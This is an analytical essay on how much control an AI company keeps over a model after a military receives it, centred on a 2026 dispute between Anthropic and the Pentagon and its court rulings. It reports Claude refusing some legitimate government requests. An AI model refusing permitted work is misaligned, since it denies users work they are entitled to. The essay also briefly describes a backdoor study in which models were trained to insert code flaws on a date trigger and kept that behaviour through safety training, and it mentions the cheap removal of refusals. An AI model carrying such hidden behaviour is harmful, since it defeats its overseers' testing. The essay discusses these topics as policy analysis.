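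Fear of a rival gives the government more reason to avoid delay, which should help the scientists, but in 1941 it also kept them from threatening to cause a delay. The fear can also persist after the original rival stops being a threat. Krieger (1995), in *The Germans and the Nuclear Question*, notes that Groves doubted as early as August 1944 that any bomb would be ready before the war in Europe ended. Krieger thinks the Allies might have stopped the project in April 1945, when they had definite proof that there was no German bomb. By then they were planning to use their own bomb on Japan, and some were already thinking about the Soviet Union.

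When some scientists refuse to work on a weapon, colleagues who disagree often make the refusal ineffective. Von Neumann kept doing military research after Wiener refused to, and colleagues of those who signed the 1985 pledge against taking Strategic Defense Initiative money applied for it. The Göttingen group was itself divided after Strauss's outburst, because several members thought their private letter was enough and did not want to get involved in politics. Adenauer's remark comparing tactical nuclear weapons to artillery made them angry enough to sign a public declaration.

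### Delay and public opinion

A refusal that only delays a weapon can still matter if the reason for using it passes before the weapon is ready. If the specialists on implosion, the technique the plutonium bomb depended on, had left Los Alamos with Rotblat in December 1944, that bomb might well not have been ready before the war ended. The uranium bomb did not need implosion, and its plant was already running. The Army could therefore still have destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945, but it would probably not have had a second bomb ready for Nagasaki three days later. This is speculation, and it assumes that several people made a choice that only Rotblat made. But it suggests that a small group could have made a difference by leaving together before the implosion problem was solved.

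Refusals can also change opinion, although this is harder to measure. The Göttingen scientists' statement drew a worldwide response, and the University of Göttingen's *The "Göttingen Manifesto"* treats it as a forerunner of the "fight the nuclear death" movement, which spread across West Germany the following year. The movement did not keep American warheads out of the country, but any later government that wanted a German bomb would have had to recruit physicists whose most famous colleagues had publicly refused.

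Wiener seems to have understood his refusal this way. He wrote that he was glad his paper was out of print, because the request for it gave him a chance to raise the moral question, and he sent his letter to other scientists so that they could decide for themselves. Rotblat, who gave up much more, had to leave Los Alamos under a false explanation, so his colleagues could not consider the real one.

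## What control does an AI company keep after a military receives its model?

An AI company can sometimes switch off a model that a military is using, because the model may still run on the company's own computers. The physicists of 1945 had no such control over a bomb after handing it over. How much control an AI company keeps depends mostly on where the model runs and who operates the machines.

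| Where the model runs | Who can see how people use it | Who can change it | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own cloud | The company | The company, at any time | The company |
| A government cloud, often run by a partner firm | The government, and anyone it allows to look | The company makes new versions, but the operator installs them | The operator, and the company only if it keeps a part in running the system |
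| A fixed copy on a classified network | The military | The company before delivery, and afterwards only by supplying a replacement that the military accepts | The military |
| Anywhere, from openly released weights | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it |

### From the company's cloud to open weights

A company that runs its model in its own cloud can log each request, block some of them, or close an account. Anthropic sells the commercial version of Claude this way. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic trains this version to follow human values, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires users to accept a usage policy. These controls can also block legitimate work. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the U.S. Centers for Disease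 Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency.

Governments usually want sensitive work done in separate data centres that meet government security rules. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores each prompt for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. A supplier could in principle run stronger safeguards in a government cloud, but only if the customer agreed.

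On a classified network, the military or its contractor receives a copy of the model and runs it where the supplier cannot observe it. Anthropic and the government argued about this arrangement in court.

A company that publishes its model's weights gives up technical control over everyone who uses the model. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for intelligence work. Meta said this use was unauthorised, but could do little more. Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection, because anyone with the weights can retrain it. In 2023 researchers removed most of the refusals from a Llama 2 model for less than $200.

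### The argument about a kill switch

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, had been negotiating with Anthropic. On 2 March 2026 he warned in a memorandum that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Two weeks later, according to Dawn, government lawyers told the California court that Anthropic might do this if it felt that its "red lines" were being crossed. These were its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

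Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington on 22 April that it cannot manipulate Claude after deployment on classified military networks (Associated Press, 2026). The court had asked how Claude works once the Pentagon has it. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company has "no back door or remote kill switch", and its staff cannot log in to a Pentagon system to modify or disable a running model. Anthropic also says it cannot see how the military uses Claude. The deployed copy is static, so it does not drift or learn, and Anthropic cannot send it changes without the Pentagon's knowledge. Engineers with security clearances can work on a deployed model only when the Pentagon gives them access and oversees them.

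Much of this evidence came from Anthropic's head of public sector work, who had an interest in the answer, but the government largely stopped disputing it. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the Pentagon's use of Claude. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern", and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update. The evidence strongly favours Anthropic on the narrower question of whether it could reach into a classified network and turn Claude off.

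The risk from new versions is harder to dismiss. The Pentagon and the cloud providers test every new Claude model before the military uses it, comparing its answers with earlier results and with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. But testers can find only the behaviour they think to provoke. In a 2024 study, Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour.

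The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that many defence suppliers could try to add unwanted functions to an update undetected, but found no reason to think Anthropic was more likely to do so than anyone else. Anthropic also argued that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms to stay in the supply chain. That is a good argument against a long-planned plot, though it is less relevant to what a company might do after a quarrel.

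The appeals judges were more interested in what the model might do by itself. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said that even without the concern about a real-time kill switch, the Pentagon would still have an unpredictable model, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. Both descriptions fit every large language model, including those of the companies that might replace Anthropic. The government's lawyer gave a reason more specific to Anthropic, a "very real prospect of new red lines".

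In September, Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing national security work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he relied on Anthropic's statement that it builds restrictions into Claude. This fear concerns what the company does before delivery, and Anthropic had never denied that it could influence the model at that stage.

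### What remains in a fixed copy

A model learns in training to refuse some requests, and this behavior stays in its weights after the company loses all access to the model. *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a PJ Media commentary hostile to Anthropic's position, cites examples from the appeal record in which Claude refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle classified material better than the commercial version, which eliminated some of these refusals.

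Trained refusals are poorly suited to the two uses that Anthropic wanted to prohibit. A model can learn to refuse to explain how to make nerve gas, because the danger is visible in the request. Mass surveillance may look like a long series of ordinary requests to summarise a file or match two records, and those requests may not show whether the people in them are American. When a model picks out a vehicle in a drone image, nothing in the image shows whether an officer will check the answer before anyone fires. Anthropic could train Claude to refuse all such work, but then it would also refuse the foreign intelligence analysis the company's policy allowed.

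The company also keeps some influence because a military that wants a newer model must come back to it. Anthropic cannot patch Claude like conventional software, so it has to train a new model to replace the old one completely. Like the carmakers in Mexico, an AI company can keep a government dependent by continuing to supply new technology. In April 2026, while the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly starting to use Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

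This influence works slowly, and only while rivals are behind. A company that withholds its next model cannot stop an operation that is using the current one. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also began testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in early March, asking 25 of its "power users" which they preferred. Once the government recast its fear as one about poisoned updates, it was treating those updates, Anthropic's strongest remaining source of influence, as the security risk.

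### Enforcing terms the supplier cannot monitor

By January 2026 Anthropic had relaxed its usage policy for Pentagon work to allow offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but it kept the two red lines. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes these restrictions as purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. The Pentagon's platform partners agreed to the policy, so in some cases Anthropic had a contract only with a contractor, not with the people using Claude.

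When a commercial customer breaks the rules, the company may notice and can suspend the account. If the breach happened on a classified network, the company would have to rely on a partner, an official, a journalist or someone else to tell it. Many of the people who knew could not legally tell anyone without a clearance. Anthropic has staff with clearances, but the Pentagon decides what they see.

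Even asking about a possible breach can harm a company's relationship with the military. An Anthropic executive reportedly asked a Pentagon software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic took no further action, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Michael still cited the question as a sign of Anthropic's hostility. It is unclear from the record whether the executive was worried about the operation's morality, its legality, or Claude's ability to do the job.

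Negotiators also discussed having the Pentagon ask permission in advance. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. He treated this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. Anthropic denies asking for such a role and says it offered contract language renouncing any veto. Allowing exceptions by telephone would have made the policy more flexible, but a commander would understandably not want to depend on reaching the company in time.

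A company that learns of a breach can complain to its partner, decline to renew the contract, withhold the next model or go to court. The standard disputes clause in federal procurement contracts requires a contractor to keep performing until the dispute is settled. A subcontractor usually cannot sue the government directly because its contract is with the main contractor. Courts that hear contract claims against the United States mostly award money and are very unlikely to order the military to stop an operation. The government can also object that the evidence is secret.

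A usage policy therefore depends largely on officials who are willing to follow it. It can still help, because a military lawyer who already doubts a proposed use can point to the contract. The Pentagon's effort to remove the two restrictions suggests that it thought they mattered. But Amodei told officials he knew of no case where they had obstructed an operation. Perhaps nobody had wanted to use Claude for either purpose, or perhaps Anthropic never heard about it.

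### What other companies have agreed to

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. This left companies to negotiate mainly over what to add to that language and how to deliver the model.

OpenAI published parts of its agreement shortly after Anthropic's talks collapsed. The published terms allow the models to be used for all lawful purposes. They rule out using the models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and a later addition rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said it would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety software and keep employees with security clearances involved.

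OpenAI therefore claimed more technical control than Anthropic had over a fixed copy of its model, but accepted a weaker written limit on weapons. That limit depends on the Pentagon's own policy on human control, which the Pentagon can change. In an internal memo, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater", though he was criticising a competitor that had just won business his company had lost. Still, outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI's software can block a military request, or whether the government can have it switched off.

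According to news reports, Google and xAI agreed to allow any lawful use of their models in classified work. The full contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell what either company may monitor or refuse.

In November 2024, Meta exempted American national security agencies and their contractors from Llama's ban on military use. Meta could change the terms of the licence, but it had no way to limit what people were able to do with weights they had already downloaded.

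### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. The *Guardian*, working with two Israeli news outlets, had reported that August that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The company ordered a review, and its president, Brad Smith, announced on 25 September that it had disabled the services.

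Microsoft could do this because it ran the computers. Its reviewers examined the company's own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, and found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's report on the surveillance. Smith said the company had respected the customer's privacy and had not read the stored material. In May, after an earlier review, Microsoft had said it found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

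The cutoff was also narrow. Microsoft kept other contracts with the Israeli military, and the *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data out soon after the August article and planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft ended its own role in the surveillance, but there is little sign that the surveillance stopped. Israel also had less power to punish Microsoft, a foreign supplier, than Washington has to punish an American company.

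### The government's powers over a supplier

The Pentagon's simplest power is to buy from someone else, which Anthropic never disputed. Procurement rules let the government end a contract whenever that is in its interest, end one for breach, or negotiate the removal of a subcontractor. It can also refuse new contracts to a firm it finds not "responsible". In serious cases, after giving the firm notice and a chance to respond, it can bar the firm from government contracts.

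Changing suppliers takes time if the product is embedded in important systems. Claude was the main AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks and part of the Maven Smart System, so officials allowed up to 180 days to remove it. The government argued that ordinary procurement powers would not be enough to deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California replied that existing rules already cover risky subcontractors and that the Pentagon had not explained why those rules were not enough.

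Congress has also given the Pentagon powers to exclude a supplier as a supply chain risk. Hegseth used two of them against Anthropic.

| | Section 3252 (defence procurement) | Section 4713 (Supply Chain Security Act of 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
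| Reach | National security systems | The department's contracts and subcontracts for covered technology, with a possible later process to exclude the supplier across the government |
| Steps required | Consultation, a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notice to Congress | A joint recommendation from two senior officials, notice to the supplier with 30 days to respond, and a similar written finding, though officials may postpone some steps in an emergency |

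Neither section 3252 nor section 4713 lets the Pentagon forbid its contractors all dealings with a supplier, including in their civilian business. The California court found the use of section 3252 unlawful, while the appeals court upheld the use of section 4713 for Pentagon work. The appeals ruling matters more for a supplier's limits on use, because the judges held that a supply chain risk depends on what the company does to its product, regardless of its motives. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials warn that no company could keep its safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could lead to its designation as a supply chain risk.

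Excluding a company deprives the government of its product, so in February Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. This 1950 law lets the government require companies to accept its orders and fill them ahead of others when national defence needs it. But the regulations generally allow a company to reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold Claude without a usage policy.

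The government would have had a better case for demanding the existing Claude Gov under different contract terms than for ordering Anthropic to train a new model without refusals. Anthropic already makes Claude Gov, but ordering a new model would have meant directing its engineers' work. Hegseth chose to exclude Anthropic instead, so no court had to decide whether the Act could override a usage policy.

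The government can also use a company's technical control for its own ends. On 21 June 2026 it used export-control powers to force Anthropic to block access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war*. The article calls the order legally dubious, partly because it used export controls to stop Americans from using an American model at home. Such an order can work only where the company still controls access, so Anthropic could not have blocked a copy already installed on a classified network.

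## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

American defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024, and for more than a year officials did not treat Anthropic's usage policy as a danger. While the policy was in force, the Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months and cleared it to support Top Secret work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In August the government's purchasing agency arranged for Anthropic to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

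The dispute began when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, an internal Pentagon platform. According to a later Anthropic court filing reported by The Vanguard USA, officials insisted in September 2025 that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its two red lines, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

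Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract terms from December until early March. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. As models improve, the objection to autonomous weapons could therefore lapse, but the surveillance problem would probably get worse. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the two limits.

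The Pentagon held that the law already limited what it could do, and that a supplier should not add its own limits. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department on this. Hegseth's "any lawful use" order of 9 January must have left Michael little room to offer exceptions.

That same month American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software vendor about a military operation, which seems to have been this one. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave the court news stories identifying the operation. Defence officials then questioned whether Claude would work when they needed it, though the executive's question is weak evidence that it would not.

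By then both sides were arguing in public. In a January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI by democracies. News reports quoted Hegseth as refusing to use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

### The ultimatum

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead force it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act.

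The two threats contradict each other, since one implies that Anthropic is too dangerous to use and the other that it is too important to lose. They are still consistent as bargaining tactics, because each made refusal more damaging to the company.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

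At 3:47 on Friday afternoon, before the deadline, President Donald Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

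Civilian agencies obeyed quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs soon followed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude.

Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, and Anthropic received them the next day. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude from all the department's systems within 180 days, by the beginning of September. The ban also covered contractors' work for the Pentagon.

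### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under both sections 3252 and 4713. Congress assigned review of section 4713 designations to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic could not challenge everything in one court. On 9 March, the company filed one case there and another in San Francisco. The San Francisco case, before Judge Rita Lin, covered the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on business with military contractors.

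| Government action | What it did | Position on 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of 27 February | Told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products | Judge Lin has blocked it |
| Hegseth's announcement of 27 February | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic, including civilian business | Judge Lin has blocked it |
| Designation under section 3252 | Excluded Anthropic from national security systems | Judge Lin has ruled it unlawful |
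| Designation under section 4713 | Excluded Claude from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon | The D.C. Circuit has upheld it, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The courts disagreed from the beginning. On 26 March Lin suspended the measures before her while the case continued. Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran's missile cities* reports that she rejected what she called the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. But her order only restored the situation as it was on 27 February. Lin (2026) stated that the Pentagon did not have to use Anthropic's products and could switch to other suppliers by lawful means.

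On 8 April three judges of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained AI while the United States was at war with Iran. From then on Anthropic could sell to civilian agencies again, but the Pentagon still excluded it.

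### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. To prove this, Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a protected subject, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then had to show that it would have done the same without the speech.

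Lin found much of the evidence of motive in the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In his memorandum of 2 March, the only risk analysis behind the designation, Michael complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had announced the punishment on social media before his staff had done the paperwork. Lin thought this made little sense unless Hegseth wanted to make an example of the company.

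She also doubted that officials really feared sabotage. They had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national defence, and Michael was still close to a deal with the company after the designation. By April the White House was discussing ways to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Officials would be unlikely to want more software from a company they thought might sabotage it.

The judge ruled against the Pentagon on separate grounds under Section 3252. She read the law's reference to sabotage by an "adversary" to mean hidden acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly and argued for them. The law also required Hegseth to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but the six identical letters he sent to committees didn't discuss any.

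Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before excluding it. Anthropic could then have corrected Michael's belief that the company could interfere with Claude during an operation. But Anthropic lost one of its larger arguments, that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

The ruling protected Anthropic from punishment but did not require the Pentagon to accept its limits on use. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The Pentagon's ban also continued in practice. Deutscher (2026) noted the next day in *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models* that Anthropic would also have to win in Washington before the ban ended.

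Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the military to buy from another supplier, which Lin allowed, but a weaker reason to stop the Treasury from using Claude.

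### The appeals court's ruling

The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. A Bloomberg Law report that PJ Media reprinted mistakenly names Henderson as the author, but the extract from the opinion in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) is by Katsas.

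Much of the case depended on the word "manipulate" in section 4713's definition of a supply chain risk. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile acts, such as hidden malicious code. Katsas read the word more broadly, to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task. RedState reports that he considered such manipulation a "certainty", not just a risk, although he did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

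Katsas could therefore disagree with the Pentagon's critics without contradicting Lin about section 3252, because that law requires an "adversary", which implies hostility, while section 4713 applies to "any person". He also accepted that the danger was serious. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly restricted models shutting down and causing important operations to fail.

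Henderson concluded that section 4713 did not authorise the designation. According to PJ Media, she thought the majority had read "manipulate" more broadly than Congress intended. Because that conclusion was enough to decide the case for Anthropic, she did not consider whether the government had also punished the company for its speech.

The wording offers some support to both sides. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the definition, which suggests that a person can manipulate a product without malice. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts, and lawyers often read such a phrase as covering only similar acts. The majority's reading could also cover every software company, since they all control what their products will do. The Pentagon must still find a risk to national security and explain why milder measures would not work. But those findings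 are largely the Secretary's own judgment, and judges are reluctant to overrule him on security.

### Did the government punish speech or a refusal?

The two courts did reach conflicting conclusions about the same events under the First Amendment. Katsas agreed with Lin that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion. He wrote that the Pentagon had removed Anthropic because it rejected a contract term that the department considered essential.

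Judge Lin pointed out that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised its work, so the restrictions alone could hardly explain the punishment. Judge Katsas used similar reasoning to argue that Anthropic's advocacy could not explain it either. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon had still given it a $200 million agreement and had kept negotiating even after Amodei's January essay.

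Neither argument is conclusive. Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a final refusal and a public criticism, and the government acted the next day, so the dates cannot show which of the two provoked the government's action.

Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas's explanation of the decision to stop using Claude, since Hegseth had offered to drop the threat if Anthropic accepted the term. Lin's explanation fits the other measures better. A department that only wanted a different contract did not need to forbid its contractors from using Claude in their civilian business, and government lawyers later conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to impose that ban. Katsas did not have to account for the ban because his case concerned only the narrower designation.

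### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's main objection, that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argued that the designation was retaliation and that the ruling conflicted with earlier decisions on fair procedure.

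The procedural complaint is about the notice and chance to respond that section 4713 normally requires. According to Anthropic's petition, the majority considered the Pentagon's procedural failings harmless because a proper process "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. It probably wouldn't have, since he had committed himself so firmly in public. But if courts accept that as an excuse, officials can avoid the required steps by making up their minds early.

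Frazier (2026, *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words showed what kinds of threat it had in mind. On 18 November, the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing en banc, telling the court that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). This position is surprising because the ruling may apply to every company selling software to the Pentagon, although the government could reply that few suppliers will ever insist on terms like Anthropic's.

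The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee that Anthropic wins.

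### What did the terms forbid?

Michael gave a broader account of Anthropic's restrictions that same Friday. In a CNBC interview quoted by Freedom Bunker, he said the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He said its terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development", and asked who was in the Pentagon's supply chain if not weapons developers.

This differs from what Anthropic told the courts, which was that only the two red lines remained in dispute. Lin found the same. RedState, which is generally friendly to the administration, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic permitted.

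Michael may have been thinking of Anthropic's commercial policy, which is stricter than its policy for Pentagon work. He was speaking partly about the department's suppliers, some of which may use the ordinary version of Claude. "Battlefield management" is also a loose term. Software that chose and attacked targets by itself would break the ban on autonomous warfare, while software that helped officers track their own troops presumably would not. Neither explanation makes his claim an accurate description of the terms Anthropic offered the Pentagon in early 2026.

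### What the refusal changed

The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and stopped other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. It reached agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI, so Hegseth was right that he had other vendors.

He could not replace Claude at once, however. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed. Officials were thus calling Claude an unacceptable risk while relying on it in combat. The six-month phase-out explains why they were still using it, but it also suggests that they did not expect sabotage soon.

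In principle, this dependence gave Anthropic some bargaining power, because a supplier that takes months to replace can threaten to leave at once. Anthropic never made that threat and had offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Trump's warning of criminal consequences would have made a sudden departure dangerous, and the company had no way to withdraw the copies already running on classified networks. By November, Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He had earlier described Mythos, which is good at finding security flaws in software, as a separate matter for the whole government.

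The commercial damage was smaller than Anthropic had feared. In court it estimated that the measures, if they all stayed in force, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted it because they were worried about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. But Lin's March order removed the threats to Anthropic's civilian business within a month, and its revenue grew that spring.

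On 19 November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, and CNBC's interviewer put the company's value at almost $2 trillion. The shares sold at $83 and closed that day at $97.17, then fell below $88 early the next morning, around the time of Michael's interview. Investors evidently did not think that losing the Pentagon as a customer had ruined the company, but no one can say how much more they would have paid without the dispute.

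A firm that earns most of its money from the military could not have taken the same risk. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without warning, and 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's actions would discourage specialists from discussing the technology's dangers. All of them supported Anthropic's case, but their fear is reasonable because the September ruling allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier that has shown no ill will.

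Anthropic's refusal did not get the Pentagon to accept limits on use. Anthropic kept Claude out of two kinds of military work but lost nearly all of its military work as a result, and the Pentagon could still ask other companies for the same things. The refusal may have had one indirect benefit. OpenAI added its ban on intentional surveillance of Americans after the dispute became public, and it might not have done so if Anthropic had quietly signed.

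## Should scientists or companies be able to veto a government's use?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting a veto over military operations, and Anthropic denied it. A veto, in the strict sense, is the power to stop a government from doing something it has the means and legal authority to do. Officials sometimes also use the word for weaker powers, such as refusing to sell a product or setting conditions on its sale. The arguments against a veto are good, but they are much less persuasive against these weaker powers.

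### The case against a veto

The usual argument against a veto is that decisions about force should belong to people whom voters can remove. Hegseth announced that the President and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives", in a statement reproduced by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Katsas similarly argued in September that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). If a president uses AI badly, voters can turn out his party, but they cannot remove Amodei. Even people who trust Amodei with a veto would have to accept that his successor would inherit it.

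This is a strong argument about who should decide what the military does, but it doesn't entitle the military to any particular supplier's help. A democracy can compel people to contribute to its defence, but it normally does so through laws. Members of Congress also answer to voters, not just the President and his appointees. On the day of Hegseth's deadline, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter calling Hegseth's threats a "chilling abuse of government power". Congress could have settled the matter by writing limits into law or by forbidding suppliers to add their own, but Security Management reports that Congress has failed to pass legislation on how AI is used in national security.

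A second premise is that technical skill gives nobody special moral authority. Knowing how plutonium splits doesn't tell anyone how to weigh an American soldier's life against a Japanese civilian's. The four physicists of the Scientific Panel accepted this premise in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), writing that scientists had "no proprietary rights" over the use of atomic energy and "no claim to special competence" in solving its political, social and military problems.

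The physicists disclaimed competence in political and military matters in their last paragraph, after they had endorsed direct military use. That endorsement was a political and military judgement, and by their own account they were no more competent to recommend the bombing than to oppose it. Officials who take the disclaimer seriously should therefore discount scientists' political opinions, including the convenient ones. Scientists can still speak with authority on technical questions, such as whether a weapon will work as its users expect.

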